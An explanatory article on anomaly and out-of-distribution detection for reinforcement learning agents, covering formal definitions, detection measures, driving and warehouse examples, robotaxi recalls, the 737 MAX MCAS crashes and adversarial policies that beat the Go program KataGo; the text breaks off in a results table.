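# Anomaly Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Safety-Critical Settings

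## Why trained agents meet situations they were not trained for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a new observation of its surroundings and a score for how well it is doing, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Anomaly detection is a separate field whose methods identify data that differ markedly from the norm, such as a fraudulent payment or a faulty part on a production line. Engineers combine the two by giving a trained agent a detector that raises an alarm when the agent's situation stops resembling the ones it met in training. The combination matters most where a wrong action can hurt someone, as with cars and industrial robots.

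### What an agent learns

Fraunhofer IKS's introduction *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) starts with the usual example, chess. The agent proposes moves and receives a high reward for a win and a low one for a loss, but it isn't told which moves won the game. Unlike in supervised learning, where every training example comes with the correct answer, the agent has to discover good moves itself, so it divides its games between trying new moves and repeating ones that worked before.

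The state is how the world is at a given moment, and the observation is what the agent's sensors report of it. The two are the same in chess but differ on a road, where a van can hide a cyclist from the cameras. The dynamics are how the state changes in response to an action, such as how much a car slows when it brakes. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters until the rewards are high.

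Mathematicians put all this into one object, the Markov decision process. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, write it as a tuple:

M = (S, A, r, f, μ₀)

S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions. The reward function r gives a number for each pair of state and action. The transition function f is the dynamics: it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The last item, μ₀, gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" stands for an assumption, namely that the current state contains everything about the past that has a bearing on the future. The agent's goal is a policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

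J(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) defines each part of the decision process for driving. The agent observes the other vehicles, the layout of the road, the traffic lights and its route. Its action is two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and the dynamics come from a simplified model of a car's motion. The reward consists of two penalties. The first applies when the car is within a metre of another vehicle and equals one minus the gap in metres, so a gap of 40 centimetres gives a penalty of 0.6. The second begins when the car is within a metre of the edge of the road and increases at the same rate, up to a maximum of 2 when the car is a metre or more off the road. The discount factor γ is 0.92, so a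 penalty eight steps ahead counts for about half as much as one now.

That reward has no term for red lights or for making progress. The researchers therefore added imitation learning, which trained the policy to copy more than 100,000 miles of recorded human driving from San Francisco. The final policy maximises a weighted sum of the reward and the policy's similarity to the human drivers.

### A fixed policy in a changing world

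Learning normally stops before deployment. In the procedure that Haider and colleagues describe, developers train the agent until its rewards and safety are acceptable, freeze the policy's parameters, and then deploy it. The frozen policy reflects its training distribution, meaning the situations the agent met in training and how often it met each one.

Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS use the term "closed world" for the assumption that an agent will work in the same environment in which it trained. The assumption does no harm in a board game, since the rules will not change. It is also part of the usual mathematical framework. In *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021) point out that the usual definition of a Markov decision process takes the dynamics to be stationary, meaning that the same function f describes them at all times.

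Haider and colleagues point out that hidden properties of the environment do little damage while they stay constant, but once something disturbs them, the agent no longer observes the full state. For example, a policy trained on a car with sound brakes did not need to observe brake strength, because it never varied. When the brakes are worn, the observations at the start of a stop look the same as in training, so the policy issues the same braking command and the car rolls further.

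Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms return an action for any input, including inputs unlike those used in training. Haider and colleagues describe the result as silent failure, in which the agent keeps producing commands with no sign of uncertainty about its current input.

One remedy would be to let the agent keep learning after deployment, as Sodhani and colleagues propose for changing environments. Waymo instead updates its cars through periodic software releases. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes how Waymo reviews each safety-relevant release against twelve acceptance criteria beforehand, so between releases a car relies on what it had learned by the last one.

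The other remedy is to train on everything beforehand. Waymo (2026), presenting a model that generates artificial driving scenes, said its software drives billions of miles in simulation and meets events as unusual as a vehicle coming the wrong way down the road. Yet in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company concedes that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and adds that driving with no human aboard reveals novel situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has a commercial reason to praise its many driverless miles, but it also runs one of the largest simulation programmes in the industry, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

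Lu and colleagues measured how much a better training method can reduce driving failures. They ranked ten-second stretches of recorded driving by how likely a collision or near miss would be if an existing Waymo planner drove them again in simulation, and then tested their policies on the hardest 1 percent. The best policy that only imitated people hit something or left the road in 4.2 percent of these stretches. The policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning did so in 2.6 percent, which is 38 percent less but still about one failure in every 39 attempts. A weakness of the simulation was that other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the test car. In 15 of the 40 failures that the researchers classified for the combined policy, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had departed from its recorded path.

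### The argument for early detection

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, built the case for detectors on this mismatch between training and use. They expect the mismatch to be the rule for real-world agents, and they give examples from the road: weakened brakes, people walking in the carriageway, a driver on the wrong side, new kinds of road sign. Their paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and contains no experiments. The conclusion is blunt all the same. They call detection indispensable in safety-critical settings and think that going without it carries far too many risks. Set out as premises, the reasoning runs like this:

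1. Agents in real use will meet situations that nobody foresaw in training.
2. They will act in those situations anyway.
3. Their actions can create further anomalies, for which training has not prepared them either.
4. Early detection leaves time to respond.
5. The response does less harm than carrying on would have done.

If all five conditions hold in a given case, early detection prevents a failure there. Müller and colleagues argue that the mismatch occurs and that anomalies lead to more anomalies. They assert that a detector can give early warning, but offer no evidence of how early. They suggest switching to a more conservative policy or handing control to a human, and list the design of a suitable response as future work. They do not discuss the harm that a response might do.

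In their example, someone has moved a shelf, but a robot drives as if the shelf were still in its old place and runs over it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the robot.

At first, only the shelf's position is unusual, and a robot that halted there might have lost a few minutes. But the policy issues its next driving command as usual. After the collision, goods lie on a floor that was clear in training. If the damage has reached the wheels or sensors, the dynamics or observations have changed too, and the policy faces three unfamiliar conditions, two of them caused by the robot. Müller and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on lifelong learning between passive change, which the agent does not influence, such as the moved shelf, and active change, which its own behaviour shapes, such as the spilled goods. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test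 suite for detectors, that every action of an agent alters the state it will meet next, whereas an image classifier's inputs come from outside.

The warehouse story is invented, and a real warehouse would be less tidy. The detector has to flag the moved shelf without also flagging every harmless pallet in a new place. Müller and colleagues warn against assuming that all anomalies are dangerous, and Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision.

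Broad training helps a robot handle surprises like the shelf, but a detector can still be useful because such training often teaches the policy to ignore whatever doesn't affect its task. Müller and colleagues give the example of a car whose only goal is to get from one point on a motorway to another. It might ignore signs of a forest fire that a detector could report to an operator. They would like an agent that responds sensibly to new situations and a detector that still reports them, but they consider it an open question whether training the agent this way makes the detector less effective. The following sections compare the five premises with evidence from experiments and incidents.

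### Learned agents at work

In April 2022, Fraunhofer IKS wrote that reinforcement learning was not yet common in real-world use. Since then, its use has advanced most in driving. Waymo, which trains its cars partly with reinforcement learning, had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026.

Much of the machine learning used in warehouses is not reinforcement learning. In 2025 Amazon announced its millionth robot, across more than 300 facilities, and DeepFleet, a model that coordinates the robots' movements. Amazon describes DeepFleet as a generative foundation model and expects it to improve the robots' travel time by 10 percent. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses machine learning to adjust where a robot's suction cups grip a package and which cups it uses. Over more than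 2 million picks, the method failed 20 percent less often than hand-made rules for choosing the grip.

Reinforcement learning itself is used to manage flow in warehouses. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) models the warehouse floor as a Markov decision process. The state includes the number of large totes (storage bins) on the floor, the queues at human and robot stations, and the number of items in a tote. The reward penalises deviation from a desired share of large totes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the rate at which packages move through a busy warehouse. The agent learns offline, from a fixed record of past operation. This avoids trial and error in a working warehouse, but such agents are known to extrapolate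 badly beyond the record.

Haider and colleagues count dexterous robot manipulation, steering stratospheric balloons and controlling blood glucose among the successes of reinforcement learning. Mittag and colleagues list industrial control, robotics and driving as fields where conditions in use often differ from those in training. The systems in these warehouse papers choose grips, allocate bins and set rates, so none is quite like the robot in the shelf story, which steers itself by its own learned policy.

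### What a robotaxi incident is evidence of

Much of the real-world evidence on unfamiliar situations comes from road incidents, but robotaxis are only partly trained by reinforcement learning. They combine learned perception, a planner trained partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement, and hand-written rules, in proportions that differ between companies. When a robotaxi drives into a flooded street, the incident can help show whether the system met something outside its training, whether it acted anyway, and whether anything on board or in the control room caught the problem in time. It cannot show that reinforcement learning was at fault, because the cameras may have missed the water or a rule may have misfired.

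Waymo's 2022 driving study was done in simulation and left the combination with a rule-based fallback layer to future work. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024), also largely from Waymo, applied reinforcement learning to the simulated road users around the test car, not to the car's own planner. Waymo describes its product most plainly in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It describes an "inner learning loop" in which the Driver, its name for the driving software, learns by reinforcement from rewards and penalties in simulation. An outer loop draws on real trips. An automated critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the new version is released only after simulation tests and a safety review. Waymo does not give the reward function there, or say how much of the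 Driver's behaviour comes from reinforcement and how much from human examples.

Waymo's cars rely less on hand-written rules than many people suppose, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an independent account based on Waymo's papers and an interview with its co-chief executive. Waymo's network has separate modules, but training sends error signals back through all of them. At the end, an independent onboard layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer AI-based and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is more than a set of fixed rules.

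Other companies divide the driving task differently. Zoox (2026) splits its driving software into localization, perception, prediction, planning and control, and adds a collision check with its own perception and algorithms. In *Technical Speaking*, Hu (2025) describes Motional's move from rule-based planning to a planner that learns to drive like a human, with reinforcement learning to correct small errors before they accumulate and take the car into unfamiliar situations. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further and train single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A Waymo vice-president told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that systems relying only on such a network could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that this view also suits Waymo, which has the longest head start. The distinction is a matter of degree,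 since Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its network.

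## Anomaly, hazard and failure told apart

A detector measures how unfamiliar a situation is, but its purpose is to prevent harm. Four terms help to keep the two apart.

An anomaly is an observation, transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) or sequence that departs markedly from normal operation. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training distribution does not cover it, under a stated measure of similarity. Anomalies are often OOD, but not always, because developers can include rare faults, such as a burst tyre, in training. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not it is unfamiliar. Its importance depends on the risk, which Haider and colleagues define as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its task or its safety rules require.

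Researchers use these words loosely. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) points out that papers often treat anomaly detection and OOD detection as the same thing, and that some definitions conflict. In *OIL-AD* (2024), anomalies occur in the agent's own decisions, for instance when it pursues an abnormal goal.

Familiarity and danger can occur in any combination:

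| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Driving: a car follows a lorry at a steady distance on a dry motorway. Warehouse: a robot carries a bin down an empty aisle. | Driving: a child stands at the kerb between parked cars. Warehouse: a worker steps out at a blind corner that robots pass every hour. |
| Unfamiliar | Driving: a hot-air balloon drifts over the fields beside the road. Warehouse: pallets arrive in film of a new colour. | Driving: the brakes have worn since training, so every stop takes longer. Warehouse: somebody has moved a shelf into the robot's route. |

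A detector of unfamiliar situations distinguishes between the rows of the table, but an operator cares about the columns. It may raise an alarm for the balloon and none for the child. The missing alarm is acceptable if the policy has learned to slow down near children, but the detector cannot determine whether it has.

Failures can happen in any of the four cells. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it would help to have a perfect detector, one that flags every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones. The tests used image classifiers rather than agents, so every familiar image had a known correct answer. In at least half of the 18 experiments where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors. The missed errors were all on familiar kinds of image.

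An agent can also complete its task dangerously. When Haider and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a box 20 times heavier than in training, it delivered the box in 82 of 100 attempts but dropped it from a dangerous height in 30, so at least 12 of the successful attempts included a dangerous drop.

### Ways to measure the unknown

A frog is clearly unknown to an image classifier that sorts cats from dogs, because the classifier has a fixed list of classes. An agent has no such list, so Haider and colleagues give several definitions of the unknown, each better suited to some anomalies than others.

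The strictest definition treats any state, transition or episode that did not occur in training as unknown. This lets developers make firm guarantees about behaviour they have already observed, but it leaves no room for generalisation. A self-driving car would trigger the alarm almost constantly, since no two camera images are identical.

Any looser definition needs a measure of similarity. The simplest compares the current state s with a state u from training:

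sim(s, u) = −‖s − u‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, and the minus sign gives nearby states a higher similarity. This measure works for extreme states, such as a box at the edge of a table, but it misses worn brakes, which do not show in the observations at the start of a stop.

Comparing whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, involves adding up such distances step by step. This accounts for time only crudely. A familiar lane change made two seconds late can score as very different, while a swerve that stays close to a familiar path scores as similar. Haider and colleagues add that the measure scales badly with the number of variables and time steps.

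To find the worn brakes, a detector can compare the dynamics. A neural network f learns from training data to predict the next state from the current state s and the action a. The detector then compares the prediction with the state s′ that actually follows:

sim = −‖f(s, a) − s′‖

The measure now flags a car that rolls further than predicted, but only after the agent has acted. It can also miss an unusual state that obeys the usual physics.

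Engineers can also collect properties such as friction, brake wear and load into a variable called the context, and compare contexts. This isolates a change in one of those properties but does not capture the meaning of objects in a scene. A measure of similarity in meaning would group a van with a lorry and separate both from a horse, regardless of their pixels. Haider and colleagues know of no universal measure of this kind.

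Two further definitions of similarity depend on the agent's goal. The first treats two states as similar if the agent can expect similar future rewards from them. This ignores harmless novelty, such as a balloon, but it also misses any danger that the reward omits, and a deployed agent usually receives no reward to compare. The second compares tasks by the states the agent goes through. A robot arm that throws boxes goes through very different states from one that picks them up, even in the same room. This comparison detects a change of task but not a change in the room.

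Somebody has to choose the cut-off for any measure of anomaly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and then 38 percent. They found no objective point at which the photographs became out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Three causes of the unknown

Haider and colleagues trace unknown situations to a changed environment, a lack of exploration or insufficient learning. When an agent explores too little, parts of an unchanged environment remain new to it. When it learns too little, it has met the situation before but still cannot handle it, perhaps because its network was too small or because later training overwrote what it had learned. Haider and colleagues call both problems known unknowns because developers could in principle discover them in the training environment. They call changes in the environment after training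 unknown unknowns.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give a roughly parallel example with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside what a car built for Europe is meant to handle. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn another sign because developers tuned the training for the best overall score. Comparison with the training data can detect the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the badly learned one, because it is in the data. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images.

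### Familiar and unfamiliar contexts

Müller and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form, the block contextual Markov decision process, which they take from Sodhani and colleagues:

(C, S, A, M), with M(c) = {Tᶜ, Sᶜ}

C is the set of contexts, and S and A are the states and actions as before. The function M gives each context c its own dynamics Tᶜ and observations Sᶜ. For a car, one context might be a dry road with working brakes and another an icy road. The context can change in the middle of an episode (a single run of the task). Müller and colleagues chose this model because it allows such changes, and a detector has to recognize ice within moments rather than on the next trip.

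They divide the contexts into a normal set and an anomalous set, with no overlap and nothing left over. Detection then means finding a score p such that

p(c) > p(c′) for every normal context c and every anomalous context c′

The agent never observes c, so the detector has to infer it from the observations and how they change. Developers have data from only some of the normal contexts, so the first snow of winter may look anomalous even if the car handles snow well.

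The definition does not include danger, and its sharp division between the two sets is an idealisation. Brakes wear gradually, and the model does not fix the point at which they become anomalous. The word "block" refers to another strong assumption. In the simpler block model, each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state, as *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. Traffic breaks that rule whenever a van hides a cyclist, because the same camera image fits a street with or without the cyclist.

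Müller and colleagues leave rewards out of the context. In *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning* (2022), the context determines the reward as well, so a new task also counts as a new context.

### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues classify anomalies by the part of the decision process that changes. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics, as when dirt covers a camera lens. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, as when tyres lose grip. Both can occur at once. In their example, a hailstorm disturbs a car's camera images and makes the road slippery.

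The names come from supervised learning, where a semantic shift is a change in the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues use "semantic" for changes in the dynamics. Haider and colleagues use the same word for the meaning of a scene, which can mislead readers of both papers.

The moved shelf fits this scheme awkwardly. It changes what the robot observes and leaves the physics as it was, so by the letter of the definition it is a sensory anomaly, although every sensor works correctly. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a finer division. They take the joint probability of everything in one step of interaction, namely the state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, and split it into five factors. In the usual notation:

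p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the factors describe where the agent starts, what its sensors report, how the running policy produces actions, how the world responds and how rewards arise. The moved shelf changes the starting state, the dirty lens changes the sensor reports, and ice changes the world's response. According to Wibowo and colleagues, the label OOD means only that conditions differ between training and use, without specifying which factor changed. A method that handles one kind of change may therefore do badly with another. None of the studies they selected tested a change in the sensor reports or in how the running policy produces actions.

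### Generalisation against detection

Methods that help an agent generalise often teach it to ignore differences. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with environments that differ only in their visual background. They share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them and the background is a distraction. Other methods treat two states as equivalent if they lead to similar rewards and later states.

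Müller and colleagues call the resulting conflict the generalisation-detection dilemma. For the motorway car in their forest-fire example, a burning hillside and a green one are equivalent, at least until smoke reaches the road. The problem gets worse when the reward omits something important, and Müller and colleagues think a complete objective is hard or even impossible to write for complicated safety-critical tasks. Lu and colleagues' driving reward, for example, omits red lights, so an agent that kept only the information relevant to that reward would use a traffic light only as a clue to what other cars will do.

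However, a policy that copes with a new situation does not need an alarm. At the first step of the brightness test, the network still classified 80 percent of the photographs correctly, so a detector that rejected them all would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one. Müller and colleagues concede that detection may not be worthwhile for easily foreseen disturbances, such as random sensor noise, because robust training often handles them directly. They also warn that too many alarms cause alert fatigue.

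*Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to unfamiliar actions, for agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. Conventional methods penalise every action that departs from the record. The new method predicts the state an unfamiliar action would lead to and checks whether that state is familiar. If it is, the method compares that state's value with the value of the state the best familiar action would lead to, so an unfamiliar action can count as beneficial.

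Müller and colleagues suggest combining generalisation with detection by having experts specify which variations are irrelevant. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) does this in a limited way. It varies the physical parameters of a simulation and uses a small dataset from the intended setting to judge, before deployment, whether that setting is in-distribution. This check cannot detect a fire that breaks out during the journey. That requires a detector that runs alongside the policy. The detector should probably use more than the policy's internal features, since training may have removed information about the fire from them.

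### What a declared operating domain settles

Developers often separate acceptable from unacceptable variation by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions they designed the system for. The term comes from driving, and the European aviation regulator has adapted it to machine learning, with environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*).

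A declared domain defines where the developer's safety claims apply. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a car designed for American roads is outside its domain in Britain, even if it drives well there. Engineers can also check many of the domain's limits with explicit rules about position, speed or weather, and Dario and colleagues note that such rules are well suited to verification and certification.

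Declaring a domain does not guarantee that training covered it or that the system works inside it. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They defined most of its domain as a cone of permitted approach positions and angles. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 images in the training set lay inside the cone, so they discarded the rest before training. The network made an error on 20 percent of 2,212 test images of other runways.

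They then added a rule that rejected every image from outside the cone, which removed about a fifth of the test images. Judging from their figures, the network made an error on 22 percent of the rejected images, barely more than in the test set as a whole. The share was 21 percent for a check for unusual brightness, colour saturation and similar properties, and 38 percent for a monitor that read the network's internal features. In this test, being outside the declared domain was almost no evidence that the network was wrong.

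The domain also required clear daylight, but the rule could not check that condition because the images had no weather record. When the researchers added artificial fog, the network's error rate rose to as much as 29 percent, while the aircraft's recorded position and angles stayed the same.

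## What goes wrong when an agent acts on an anomalous observation

The case for early detection assumes that an agent will act even in situations it never trained for. A standard policy network always does, because of how it computes its output.

### Why there is always an action

When a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, its network calculates a number z for each action and turns these numbers into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

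π(a | o) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

For any observation o, even a black image or random noise, the policy gives each action a on its list a positive probability π(a | o), and these probabilities add up to 1. It cannot choose "none of these" unless developers include that as an action. If the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the network outputs it directly. Developers usually limit the output to the range the machine permits, so the network still produces a permitted angle when the camera shows only static.

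The action probabilities may become more lopsided when the input is strange. Suppose a robot reads only the position x of an obstacle, from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and training has produced z = 2x for steering left and z = 0 for steering right. With the obstacle on the far right, the probability of steering left is e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent. If the sensor then breaks and reports x = 10, a position that does not exist, the probability rises to e²⁰/(e²⁰ + 1), about two billionths short of 1. Large networks are more complicated, and their confidence sometimes drops on strange inputs, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will.

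Many algorithms also train a network to estimate the value of the current state, which is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there. Training corrects this estimate only for states the agent visits. In other states the network extrapolates, and its estimate can stay high while the agent heads for a crash.

Harm can then happen in three ways. A faulty sensor can give a false observation of a normal world. The world itself can change, for example when there is ice, so that the usual action has an unusual result even though the observation is accurate. Or something important can be hidden from the sensor. A faulty sensor and ice each change one of the five factors of Wibowo and colleagues, but a hidden object need not change any, since vans also hid cyclists during training.

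### A false observation of a normal world

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software acts on one bad reading. The software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), followed rules that Boeing's engineers wrote by hand, but like a learned policy, it turned a reading into an action. It was designed to push the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, because a wing loses lift if that angle grows too large. A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle, but MCAS used only one of the two at a time.

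On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered the same function on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

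Pushing the nose down would have been reasonable if the reading had been true, so tests of the rule with sound sensors would not have exposed the problem. The anomaly was easy to find because the two vanes on the Lion Air flight disagreed by about 21 degrees. Boeing's revised software compares the vanes and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Few cases suit early detection so well, because the disagreement was large and present before MCAS first acted, and the aircraft could fly without MCAS.

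A learned policy that read both vanes might not have been safer. If the vanes always agreed in training, the policy would have had no chance to learn what a disagreement means.

### A true observation of a changed world

On an icy road every sensor may work correctly. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow slows down at a rate of μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. From a speed v, its stopping distance on a flat road is

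d = v² / (2μg)

The car's mass cancels out. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the braking distance is about 16 metres on a dry road, where μ is around 0.7, and about 57 metres on ice, where μ is 0.2.

Suppose a policy trained only on dry roads has learned to start braking 20 metres from a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, the car stops almost 4 metres short of the obstacle. On ice, its speed after 20 metres is √(v² − 2μg · 20), where v is its initial speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. It hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, with 65 percent of its original kinetic energy. The table follows both cases from the moment the brakes engage.

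| Time since braking began | Dry road: speed and gap | Ice: speed and gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.0 m/s, 20.0 m | 15.0 m/s, 20.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 11.6 m/s, 13.4 m | 14.0 m/s, 12.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 8.1 m/s, 8.4 m | 13.0 m/s, 6.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 4.7 m/s, 5.2 m | collision at 12.1 m/s |

As with worn brakes, the observations are identical when braking begins, so the policy cannot choose differently. Each later reading on the ice is still ordinary by itself, since cars often travel at 14 m/s and often have a gap of 12.7 metres ahead. The combination of speed and gap becomes suspicious after about a third of a second, when the car could no longer stop in time even on a dry road. A detector that predicts the next speed and compares it with the measured one could detect the ice within about a tenth of a second.

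But a tenth of a second into the stop, the car has 18.5 metres left and needs 56 to stop. The collision became unavoidable earlier, when the policy kept the car at 15 m/s. To stop within 20 metres on that ice, the car would have had to start braking at no more than 8.9 m/s. A detector could prevent this crash only with evidence from before the braking, such as the air temperature or a slight slip of the wheels.

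An agent can also detect an anomaly and still respond wrongly. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Nobody was hurt, but NHTSA warned that a car entering standing water can lose control.

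### A missing observation

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the company's account, from recall filing 26E087, of a collision on 8 May 2026. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction when a Waymo car approached. The officers signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

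The car was missing two facts: the other vehicle was on its way, and the order to stop still applied. The order was part of the state of the world even while the officer was out of sight. A policy that uses only the current observation cannot tell an ordinary clear junction from one where an officer has just ordered it to wait. It needs some form of memory, for example by taking the whole history of observations as its input:

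π(a | o₁, o₂, …, o_t)

The sequence of events is consistent with the car either losing the instruction or keeping it but giving it too little weight. In either case, a detector that scored each camera image by its unfamiliarity would have found little to flag at the critical moment, because clear junctions are among the most familiar sights in driving. It might have raised an alarm earlier, when the officers were standing in the road, but the car responded to them correctly, so an operator could easily have dismissed the alarm.

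Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, along with another recall over closed freeway lanes, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported.

### Misplaced confidence in the game of Go

Researchers can learn little from the crashes about how confident the software was, but in a board game such as Go they can read a program's estimate of its chances of winning after every move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program by David Wu, plays Go far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play.

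KataGo's neural network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, the program also searches by trying out sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for some recent versions to play at a superhuman level.

Two of the routes to harm are absent in Go, because the program reads the board without error and nothing on it is hidden. The rules are also fixed, so only the opponent can be new. The opponent is part of KataGo's environment, so an unusual opponent changes the dynamics, as ice does for a car.

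Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. A new network played against a frozen copy of the program and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network with any position but could not see the network's parameters. The first successful attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, that attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

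The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker used a different trick. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it. The attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them, and the attacker eventually captures it.

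This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. Against the original version, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when the program used 4,096 visits per move. More search lowered the attacker's win rate only slowly. At 10 million visits per move, which would take a good home computer more than an hour, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

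For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate collapsed only near the end, often one move before the attacker captured the ring, so it would have been of little use as a warning signal. The attacker's estimate of its own chances was less confident and changed much more gradually.

KataGo's weakness probably comes from a rule of thumb that works in almost all positions. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of how players judge whether an eye, an enclosed empty point, protects a group. They do this partly by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the enemy holds. The count is usually reliable but can fail for groups that close into a loop. Such groups are rare in KataGo's training games, so Wu thinks the network misjudges them by extrapolating from ordinary groups.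 People can misjudge the same shapes, but they usually grasp the idea after a short explanation.

### Training against the known failure

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games, 0.08 percent at first, that started from positions with the trap already in progress. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the trap.

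In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied further defences. They tested newer KataGo networks and trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. They also replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives one newly trained attacker's win rate against each defence. The two 2023 results come from games with less search, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

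| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
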